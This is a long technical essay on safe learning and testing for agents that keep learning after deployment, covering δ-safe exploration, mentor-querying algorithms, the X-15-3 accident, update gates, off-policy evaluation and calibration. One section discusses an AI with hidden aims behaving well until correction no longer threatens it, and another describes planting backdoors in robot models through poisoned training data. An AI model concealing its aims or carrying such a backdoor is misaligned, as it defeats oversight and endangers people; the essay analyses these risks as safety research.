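An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually put any mistake right. Traps break this condition. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, although most physical systems would break before they had explored much. (Abbeel later co-wrote the paper on Adaptive Online Planning.)

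They propose limiting exploration to *δ-safe* policies, under which an agent recalled at a random moment could return to its starting state with probability at least δ. For a robot helicopter learning to fly, that means being able to land safely whenever somebody ends the experiment. The choice of δ needs care because the risk accumulates over repeated outings. A δ of 0.99 permits a 1 per cent chance of failing to return. If a helicopter runs that risk independently on each outing, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 outings.

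Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because an action near a drop can be an acceptable risk once but is almost certain to end in disaster if the agent keeps repeating it. It is also not enough for a way back to exist, because the agent may not know which way it is. Suppose a robot knows that one exit from a courtyard leads home and the other leads down a flight of stairs, but can't tell them apart. The robot should not enter the courtyard, because it would have no safe plan for getting out.

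Averaging over possible worlds also misleads an agent. If a ramp is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable, the average model gives each attempt a 50 per cent chance of success. A robot planning with that model would expect to get up after a few tries, but it actually has an even chance of being stuck for good.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. The paper's algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that a computer can check, though this also rules out some safe exploration. The algorithm worked on simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related method, in which a simulated rover starts from places known to be safe and cautiously extends that set. Both methods need some way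 to judge an action before trying it, and a robot without the knowledge to do so has to get it from someone else.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world, each with a probability. At 95 per cent pessimism, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Adaptive Online Planning, by contrast, is biased towards optimism.

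A pessimistic agent would explore very little on its own. It therefore compares its worst-case prospects with an estimate of how well the mentor would do, and defers if the mentor seems better by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. For example, if no robot has yet driven onto a railway line, a robot controlled by this agent probably won't, even if its designers never thought of railways. This protection ends once the event has happened, so a mentor who drives onto the line even once removes it. The agent is also impossible to compute in general, because it has to update its belief in a vast range of world models.

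Plaut and colleagues replace those beliefs with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step t, their agent observes an input x_t and either acts or asks the mentor, in which case it learns and takes the mentor's action. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret is the difference between two products:

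R_T = [μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the mentor] − [μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the agent]

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.37, the regret is the difference, 0.62. The goal is for this total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, which is far more demanding than having the average regret per step approach zero. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help should approach zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

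The similarity assumption, *local generalisation*, is that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ_t(x, mentor's action in x) − μ_t(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

L is a fixed number that limits how fast the risk can rise with distance.

Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the share of steps on which an algorithm asks the mentor approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To keep the risk low in every case, the algorithm must keep asking at a linear rate, on some fixed share of all steps.

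The proof uses a simple world in which each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another, so the agent can only guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

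With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action never carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, and the average is half that. An agent that asks 1,000 questions covers at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the others, so it will choose wrongly on roughly 450,000 steps. Each error carries little risk, but together they leave the agent about 1 chance in 77,000 of surviving.

### When the agent can stop asking

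The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known set that isn't too complex. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*. For policies that choose between two actions, it is the size of the largest group of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of choices. The set of rules "brake if the gap is shorter than c", for all values of c, has a VC dimension of 1, because given any two gaps, no rule brakes for the longer one but not the shorter one.

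Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the query rate can approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that they can't concentrate too heavily on a few situations. If an adversary can choose each exact input, the proof instead needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of complexity. The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible when there is no risk of catastrophe, so adding that risk doesn't make the problem unlearnable if the agent has a mentor and local generalisation holds.

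The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. It queries the mentor at random times and reduces the weight of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's answers, which limits how often it is wrong. Before it takes a policy's action, it finds the most similar past input on which the mentor took that same action. If that input is too far from the current one, it queries the mentor instead. Any remaining mistake is therefore an action the mentor took on a similar input, so local generalisation limits the risk.

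The guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of values needed to describe a situation, grows. The bound on regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million steps (T = 1,000,000) with n = 1 are a regret of 0.01 and queries on 10 per cent of steps. With n = 10, which is still far fewer values than a camera image contains, they are 0.52 and 72 per cent.

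### Does driving meet the assumptions?

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so the mentor has to be very safe over the entire run. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor. A careful human driver may be safe enough for one trip, but over the millions of miles that a fleet covers, human drivers do crash, and an agent that matched them perfectly would crash too.

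The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. A car approaching floodwater at speed can wait only seconds, and during the San Francisco blackout, answers to Waymo's cars were delayed. A delivery robot moving at walking pace fits the model better because it can usually stop and wait.

Local generalisation is even harder to satisfy. Two images of a stopped school bus can differ in little but the stop arm, yet driving on is fine in one and could kill a child in the other. Shallow and deep water can look the same from a car. A very large L would satisfy the formula, but the bound on regret is proportional to L, so it would be too loose to be useful.

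*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, discusses a similar case. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good way of describing the images would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it does need correct distances within it. A car would need to treat the stop arm as important before anyone had taught it to. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

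I therefore don't think the theorem applies to driving on open roads. Its practical value is in showing what a safety case for a learning agent must establish: that the mentor is reliable, that it answers in time, and that the agent's measure of unfamiliarity can be trusted. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect irreversible states and call for assistance, though without a guarantee of this kind.

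### Earning reward, and doing without a mentor

An agent can avoid most catastrophes without doing anything useful. The follow-up therefore adds reward and lets actions affect which states come next. Some states are traps, and the agent is never reset. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of that of a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently, so a robot stuck in the canal keeps accumulating it. Plaut and colleagues prove that both this regret and the number of questions the agent asks can still be sublinear. The key step shows that if an algorithm's total risk of catastrophe is small enough in every environment the assumptions allow, it must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

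They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It starts with no data and learns only by asking, and at n = 10 its bound still allows it to ask questions on about half the steps in a run of a million. They suggest that an initial data set could considerably reduce the number of questions.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor. At each step the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always gives a reward of zero. Following the policy can give a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with distance from familiar conditions. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, a single exploratory action taken without checking the input can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from familiar, the agent can't explore safely at all, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.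 Between these extremes, the paper's cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

Abstaining must always be safe, an assumption that fits a parked delivery robot better than a car in moving traffic. Assuming a fixed distribution also excludes many of the shifts that make learning after deployment attractive.

### Low stakes and high stakes

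Ordinary regret guarantees are still useful when no single decision matters much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting *low-stakes* if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before it has learned from an earlier one. The aim is then to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

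ρ × k × √T

Suppose a wrong turn delays the delivery robot by one minute, retraining takes effect after ten decisions, and the robot makes a million decisions. If the constant is 1, the limit is 10,000 minutes, or 0.6 seconds per decision, which hardly matters. If the worst decision kills a person instead of causing a one-minute delay, the same formula gives a limit of 10,000 deaths.

Cutting k helps only if ρ is already tolerable, because retraining cannot reverse a death. For Waymo's fleet, k has also been large, since the fleet went months without a permanent fix for construction zones.

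The same vehicle can face low-stakes decisions, such as which of two quiet streets to take, and high-stakes ones, such as whether to enter a flooded road. Designers can also make a high-stakes decision low-stakes, for example by limiting a robot's speed. But a system can be unsafe even if each of its decisions is low-stakes, because, as Christiano notes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

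Christiano had earlier proposed a model for the high-stakes case, called learning with catastrophes. In it, a reviewer can judge whether a sequence of observations and actions, real or invented, would be catastrophic. The agent can use these judgements in training but can't consult the reviewer while acting, and one real catastrophe counts as failure. The mentor in the theorems above, by contrast, has to be available during operation. Christiano's model suits a car that has only seconds to decide, but someone has to think up the dangerous cases, or find them by search, before the car meets them.

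### Hidden aims without a test phase

Whether stakes are low or high also matters in a dispute about more capable AI systems. Some alignment researchers worry that training could produce a system with aims its developers did not intend. If the system understood that bad behaviour would lead to retraining, it might behave well until that threat had passed. In the usual version, this happens when training ends and deployment begins. A system that never stops learning has no such moment, so the worry might seem not to apply to it.

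One side of the exchange argues that online learning makes betrayal less likely because the threat of modification persists, acts faster than a human decision to shut the system down, and is easier for the system to recognise. On this view, people should estimate how much the risk falls, even if they can't prove that it is zero.

The other side replies that an update comes after the action that prompts it. If a single action can do irreversible harm or put the system beyond correction, the threat of a later update doesn't prevent it. Delaying a betrayal may not even be desirable, because an early and recoverable one would serve as a warning. Both sides accept that online learning doesn't change the chance of hidden aims arising.

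I think the second side is right that the argument holds without a separate test phase, as long as the system can tell situations where betrayal would be corrected from those where it would succeed. The end of training is just one way that difference can arise. The first side has a good case in low-stakes settings, where correction always arrives in time. The dispute is about systems that can reason about their own training, and the driving and robotics failures described so far can all be explained without that ability.

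### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the experimental rocket aircraft X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

That system, the MH-96, adjusted its own *gains*, which determine how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error in the aircraft's motion. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that it raised the gains until it detected signs of instability and then lowered them. It had no reward or learned policy, but its parameters changed during use, and it found the limit of stability by approaching it. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s without the system, and it had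 flown 64 times before the fatal flight.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes an emergency that began a minute after launch, when a motor in a wing-tip experiment started to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers hadn't required environmental testing of such equipment, and the paper traces the emergency to neither the pilot, Adams, nor the controller. Adams reported malfunction lights, and ground staff saw erratic data, but the flight continued. Ground control told Adams that the aircraft was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

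Adams let the aircraft drift to the right and didn't correct it when he switched to manual control of the small thrusters that steer at high altitude. His inputs suggest he was misreading an instrument that had two display modes. The procedure also required him to disengage the MH-96 when he switched, which he apparently forgot to do. Barshi and colleagues note that his workload was extremely high and that he very likely couldn't recognise the control problems.

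The aircraft left the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to the loads from this oscillation, which the MH-96 was known to produce at or near maximum gain. They judge that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction.

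Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by assuming that one control surface lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the simulated flight despite the same fault. They conclude that the controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but a simulation of one assumed fault is far from enough to establish that.

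## Testing a system that keeps changing

The X-15-3 flew 64 times before the flight that killed Michael Adams. Engineers often cite a long run without a disaster as evidence that a dangerous machine is safe enough to use. A short calculation gives the strength of that evidence, but it assumes that every trial tested the same machine. The X-15-3 slightly violated this assumption because its controller adjusted its own gains in flight, and an agent that changes its policy as it works violates it much more.

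### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the probability that a frozen system fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. Working at 95 per cent confidence means rejecting every value of p that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

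(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 64 flights without a loss, the statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit on the loss rate at about 4.7 per cent, or one flight in 21. An aircraft that crashed once in 30 flights on average would still have an 11 per cent chance of completing 64 in a row.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, apply the same reasoning to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, close to the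 2013 figure and down from 1.19 in 2024.

Even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of failing this test, by having at least one death in 275 million miles. Once deaths occur, assessors have to estimate the death rate instead. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

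The independence assumption also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four million miles driven in a dry week don't test how a system handles floodwater, however many separate journeys they include. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to include doubt about independence in the calculation, but this can't make up for the lack of floodwater tests.

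### Four million miles between updates

An update weakens the evidence because the clean record belongs to a policy that is no longer driving. By March 2026, Waymo (2026) was driving more than 4 million miles a week. Imagine a fleet of that size that changes its policy once a week. If nobody dies in the week, the miles driven by the current version limit its death rate to

3 / 4,000,000 = 75 deaths per 100 million miles

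That is about 69 times the human rate. The cars are probably nowhere near that dangerous, but one version's record isn't enough to rule it out. Getting the limit down to the human rate would take 69 weeks without a death or an update. More frequent updates raise the limit further. For a policy that changes after every trial, the limit is almost uninformative, since one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

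More common events are easier to test. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Over a week in which a version drives 4 million miles, that is about 3 crashes instead of 15, a large enough difference to show that the version has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This would be little evidence about deaths unless deaths and injuries rise and fall together, and a new fault could change that relationship.

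Waymo's safety figures pool every software release. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which Waymo considers too few to draw a conclusion about deaths. Waymo explains, correctly, that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, but pooling can hide a bad release. If the latest version drove 4 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. Waymo assesses each release separately before deployment and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so if the cars had crashed when they entered closed freeway lanes, it wouldn't have counted those crashes.

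### When evidence from earlier versions carries over

A new version of a system usually resembles the one before, so it seems wasteful to discard the old version's record after each update. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long used the history of older systems to assess new ones, mostly for mechanical equipment, and that software makes this harder. Making a bolt slightly thicker is likely to change its behaviour only a little, but a slightly altered neural network may behave identically in almost every situation and very differently in a few, such as when a school bus is ahead.

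*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software the claim covers. For learned components, it says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible because nobody can explain well enough what the network does.

Other papers count some of the old version's test evidence towards the new one and try to work out how much should count. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. If that confidence is 100 per cent, the old version's miles count in full. At 80 per cent, the new version still needs a great deal of testing to support a claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, even if the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

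A simplified case shows why. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure that an update is ten times safer than human drivers, and thinks that otherwise it is as dangerous as they are. To become 95 per cent sure that it is safer, the assessor must raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 4.75. Each mile without a death is only slight evidence that the update is safer, so this takes about 159 million death-free miles with the new version. The confidence carried over to the update saves more than 100 million miles of testing, but the fleet would still have to drive for 40 weeks without another update.

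Evidence from earlier testing can count for much less when operating conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an unchanged vehicle moves to new conditions that are thought to be easier. In that example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions count as much as about 120 from the new ones.

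How much of the old evidence still holds after a change depends mostly on how much the engineers know about the change. When Waymo responded to the San Antonio flood by restricting where its cars could drive, it didn't change how they drove on the remaining roads, so the old evidence for those roads still held. Similarly, some safeguards come with proofs that hold whatever the policy learns. Retraining a network gives no such assurance. Engineers can run the old and new versions on recorded situations and concentrate their tests where the two choose different actions, but that comparison misses anything absent from the recordings. One changed action can also lead the new version into situations that the old one never reached.

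Developers can also limit exposure while they gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period. A few cars drive first, and if their record is good enough, more follow. This works best if the software stays the same long enough for the record to grow.

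### Forgetting

Using evidence from an earlier version to evaluate a new one relies on the new version being at least as good. Learning can make that assumption false even when every update is intended to improve the system.

A learning algorithm changes parameters to reduce the error on its current data. Many skills share the same parameters, and the basic procedure doesn't protect skills that the current data don't exercise. For example, a delivery robot might estimate its stopping distance by multiplying its speed by a single number. The right number is 1.0 on wet leaves and 0.5 on dry pavement. Learning during a dry month lowers the number to 0.5, so on the first wet morning the robot's estimate is half the distance it needs. A neural network has far more parameters and could in principle store both answers, but its skills share parameters in ways that are hard to trace.

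The usual precaution against forgetting is to mix old data into the training, as Chen and colleagues did in their single-life experiments. Engineers can also test every version on a fixed set of old situations, but they will catch a forgotten skill only if the set includes a situation that requires it. The system is most likely to forget skills it rarely uses, such as giving way to an ambulance driving on the wrong side of the road, and nobody may notice the loss in ordinary operation for months.

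### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its current skills but gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. Long training can make such a neuron output zero for every input the system receives. The learning algorithm adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error, so the parameters feeding this neuron stop changing because they no longer have any effect. As this happens to more neurons, less of the network can learn. Parameters that have grown very large cause a similar problem, because an update of the usual size barely changes the output.

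An ordinary test can miss differences in how quickly systems adapt. Two versions of a system may both score 95 per cent on today's streets, although one would adapt to a new type of scooter in an hour and the other would take a week. The difference matters if the safety argument relies on the system's ability to adapt, because the weakness appears just when conditions change. Engineers can test for it by giving a copy of the system an unfamiliar task offline and counting the examples it needs to learn the task.

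### Updates that each pass

An update gate, a test that a changed version must pass before it may act, can fail to stop the third kind of decline. Requiring proof that an update is at least as good as the current version in every respect would block nearly every update because of random variation, so the gate has to allow a small loss. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90 per cent of its deliveries and the gate accepts any version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last. Ten updates that each lose one point can all pass, leaving the robot at 80 per cent.

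Gates use such margins because detecting small losses takes many trials. Engineers would need about 11,600 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in the success rate from 90 to 89 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each of its tasks 120 times.

Drug regulators know this problem as bio-creep, from trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined the same problem in diagnostic software that its makers keep retraining. In their simulations, an update is acceptable if it improves sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and lowers neither by more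 than five points.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. In another, the developer retrained the same model on a growing pool of data, so the proposals tended to improve. The table gives sensitivity in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Rule for approving updates | Worsening updates: sensitivity at the end | Improving updates: average sensitivity over the whole period |
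|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 57.4 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 77.8 | 82.5 |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 92.2 |

Comparing each update with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by more than seven points, and specificity by almost as much, in only about nine updates. Comparing with the first version prevents that decline, but a system that has improved by ten points can then lose all ten and still be approved. In a simulation where theproposed updates alternately improved and declined, systems under this rule ended about five points below those under the other rules that tested updates.

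The most careful rule compares an update with every version approved so far. It also limits false approvals across updates, because they accumulate. If an approval test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a harmful update, a developer who submits one every week has a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one through in a year. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a moving window of 15 periods.

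They conclude that such rules control bio-creep without much effect on good updates. The table supports that for the end result, since the careful rule finished within a point of a rule that approved everything when the updates were improving. But its sensitivity averaged almost ten points lower along the way, so a medical device following it would have missed illness in some patients that a newer version would have caught.

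All of this assumes that patients and data stay much the same. When the researchers made the versions' relative performance change over time, the careful rule averaged 68.7 per cent sensitivity, compared with 71.2 per cent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses shifting data, which is also what makes learning after deployment attractive. For long-term use, Feng and colleagues suggest an automatic gate for quick updates and a full review by human experts every couple of years.

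### Drift in robot models

Robots face a version of bio-creep in which the measured score improves while something unmeasured gets worse. The task score for Wang and colleagues' robots doesn't count near misses, so the robots could have become safer or more dangerous as it rose.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of robot models that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. It finds that safety benchmarks have not kept up with the models' abilities. It lists continuous learning and fleet-level deployment under future directions, so the safety of these models over repeated updates is still largely an open problem.

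The survey also describes how an attacker could use an update to make a robot dangerous. Developers often train these models on demonstrations from varied sources, some of which may be unvetted. An attacker can use this data to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular object. Attackers get repeated chances to do this if a robot keeps training on data from the field. A gate that tests ordinary tasks would probably pass the compromised robot, because it behaves normally without the trigger.

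### Scoring the learning itself

If no version lasts long enough for a proper test, evaluators can instead judge the whole learning process. Sharma and colleagues describe a continuing score that does this by averaging the reward for everything the agent did. For safety, it makes more sense to count failures and report the worst stretch as well as the average. Suppose a bad update makes a robot fail on 20 of 100 consecutive trips before another update repairs it. Over 10,000 trips, those failures add only 0.2 percentage points to the average failure rate, but anyone who met the robot during that stretch faced a one in five risk of a failed trip.

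This kind of score accurately records past harm, including harm caused by the agent's learning. It helps predict future harm only if future updates resemble past ones, and people have already been exposed to a problem by the time the score reveals it.

### Estimating a new policy from old data

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to avoid that exposure by using recordings of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. The standard method gives each recorded trip a weight:

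weight = probability of these actions under the new policy / their probability under the old policy

Suppose the robot made 1,000 trips. It chose an alley at random for 100 of them and failed on 2. It took the street for the other 900 and failed on 9. The new policy would choose the alley half the time, so each alley trip gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each street trip a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted failures are 2 × 5 + 9 × 0.56, or about 15. The estimated failure rate therefore rises from 1.1 per cent under the old policy to 1.5 per cent under the new one, and the estimate requires no trips under the new policy.

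If the old policy never chose the alley, the data contain no alley trips to reweight. The method therefore depends on past exploration, which a cautious designer tries to limit. It can also become unreliable over long sequences of decisions. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 successive actions, the trip gets a weight of about 13,800, and a few such trips can dominate the estimate. If the first 1,000 trips include no fatal collision, the estimated rate of fatal collisions will be zero however the trips are weighted.

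Tests for *safe policy improvement* add a margin for chance. They adopt the new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its performance is still at least as good as the old policy's. In the alley example, each trip contributes a number between 0 and 5, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent upper limit of

estimated failure rate + 5 × √(3 / 2n)

With 1,000 trips, the margin is 19 percentage points, so the test would reject almost any change, good or bad. With a million trips, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points. Sharper inequalities need less data, but all such guarantees assume that the streets stay as they were when the robot recorded the trips. Developers who run the test on every update also need an error budget, for the same reason as in the medical simulations.

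### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most trials on easy situations. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration of a more efficient approach. One simulated agent in the paper had to keep a humanoid body standing, and it typically fell once in 110,000 attempts. An engineer running 10,000 random trials would have had about a 9 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

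The researchers trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed often. They then generated many possible starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median search took 33 attempts, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. For a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall, the search took 5 attempts, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

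The same predictions can help estimate how often failures occur in normal use. If the search makes a type of bend 100 times as common as it is in reality, each crash on that type of bend counts as one hundredth of a crash. If the predictor is inaccurate, the estimate needs more tests to be equally precise, but it remains unbiased as long as every situation that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

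Adversarial search suits systems that change often, because it needs only a few dozen simulated runs, which can be repeated for each version. A failure it finds is definite evidence, at least about the simulated system. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because the method assumes that the current version fails in ways related to earlier versions' failures. Forgetting can violate that assumption. If every earlier version handled kerbs well, their records won't direct the search towards kerbs, even if the current version has forgotten how to handle them. The search is also limited to the conditions it varies, so one that varies only the shape of a racetrack cannot show how the system handles floods.

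### Monitoring in service

Some faults will get through any test before release, so operators also monitor the system in use. They can track safety indicators, which are counts of events that signal harm or tend to come before it. Deaths are too rare to be a useful indicator. Injury crashes are more common, but still too infrequent to reveal a change quickly.

At Waymo's reported rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would average 2.7 injury crashes a week. If the operator set an alarm for weeks with seven or more, chance alone would trigger it in about 2 per cent of weeks. If an update doubled the true rate, the alarm would go off in only 29 per cent of weeks. With a new version every week, most updates that doubled the rate would be replaced without triggering the alarm.

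Operators can get faster warnings by counting incidents of hard braking, near misses or requests for remote help. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, a trial release to 1 per cent of the fleet would produce about 40 such incidents a week, so a doubling would be fairly obvious. The same trial would produce an injury crash only about once every 37 weeks.

Such indicators may stop tracking harm after an update. If the indicator is how often a car brakes, a policy that learns to brake less will look safer even if it now passes closer to pedestrians. An indicator can also miss a danger from the start. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes without a collision, a count of crashes would have stayed at zero. Monitoring protects people only if somebody can act on the warning, for example by restoring the previous version. That is harder for an agent that learns continuously, unless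 it regularly saves copies of its parameters and its operators know which copy was still safe.

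## When the system is too sure of itself

Counts of hard braking reveal a problem only after some cars have braked hard. An accurate estimate of the system's chance of failure would give an earlier warning. Many learned policies produce a number that engineers can read as confidence, but the number is useful only if it matches how often the system succeeds.

### Calibration

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call a robot policy perfectly calibrated if

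P(success | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

A perfectly calibrated robot completes 80 per cent of the tasks it starts with 80 per cent confidence. To measure how far a real policy departs from this, engineers calculate the *expected calibration error*. They group the policy's trials by similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

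Suppose the delivery robot crosses 1,000 roads. For 600 crossings its confidence is 95 per cent, and it completes 540 of them (90 per cent) safely. For the other 400 its confidence is 70 per cent, and it completes 280 of them (70 per cent) safely. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points.

Even with a calibration error of only three points, the robot fails twice as often in the larger group as its confidence implies. A policy with 99.9 per cent confidence and a 99 per cent success rate fails ten times as often as predicted, yet its calibration error is only 0.9 points. Calibration error is therefore a poor guide to the rare failures that matter most in safety-critical use.

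Calibration alone doesn't make a system's confidence useful. A robot that fails on 30 per cent of its crossings and reports 70 per cent confidence for each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which crossings to avoid. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), penalises this. This robot scores 0.21, while one that reported 100 per cent before every success and 0 per cent before every failure would score 0.

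Calibration also depends on the mix of conditions. If four in five of the year's crossings are dry, and the robot succeeds on 99 per cent of dry crossings and 54 per cent of wet ones, it succeeds on 90 per cent overall. A constant confidence of 90 per cent is then correct over the year but far too high in a wet month.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Suppose the robot has watched a thousand pedestrians reach a fork in the path, and half of them turned left. It can't predict what the next one will do, and watching another thousand won't help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Now suppose the robot has never driven over a wet metal grating and gives its wheels a 50 per cent chance of gripping. The probability is the same, but a few cautious attempts would settle the question. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

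The robot should leave room for the pedestrian to go either way, but it should avoid the grating, test it slowly or ask someone. What seems random depends partly on the robot's sensors. If its camera could pick up which way people were looking, the robot could learn to predict some of the movements that now seem random.

### Confidence far from the training data

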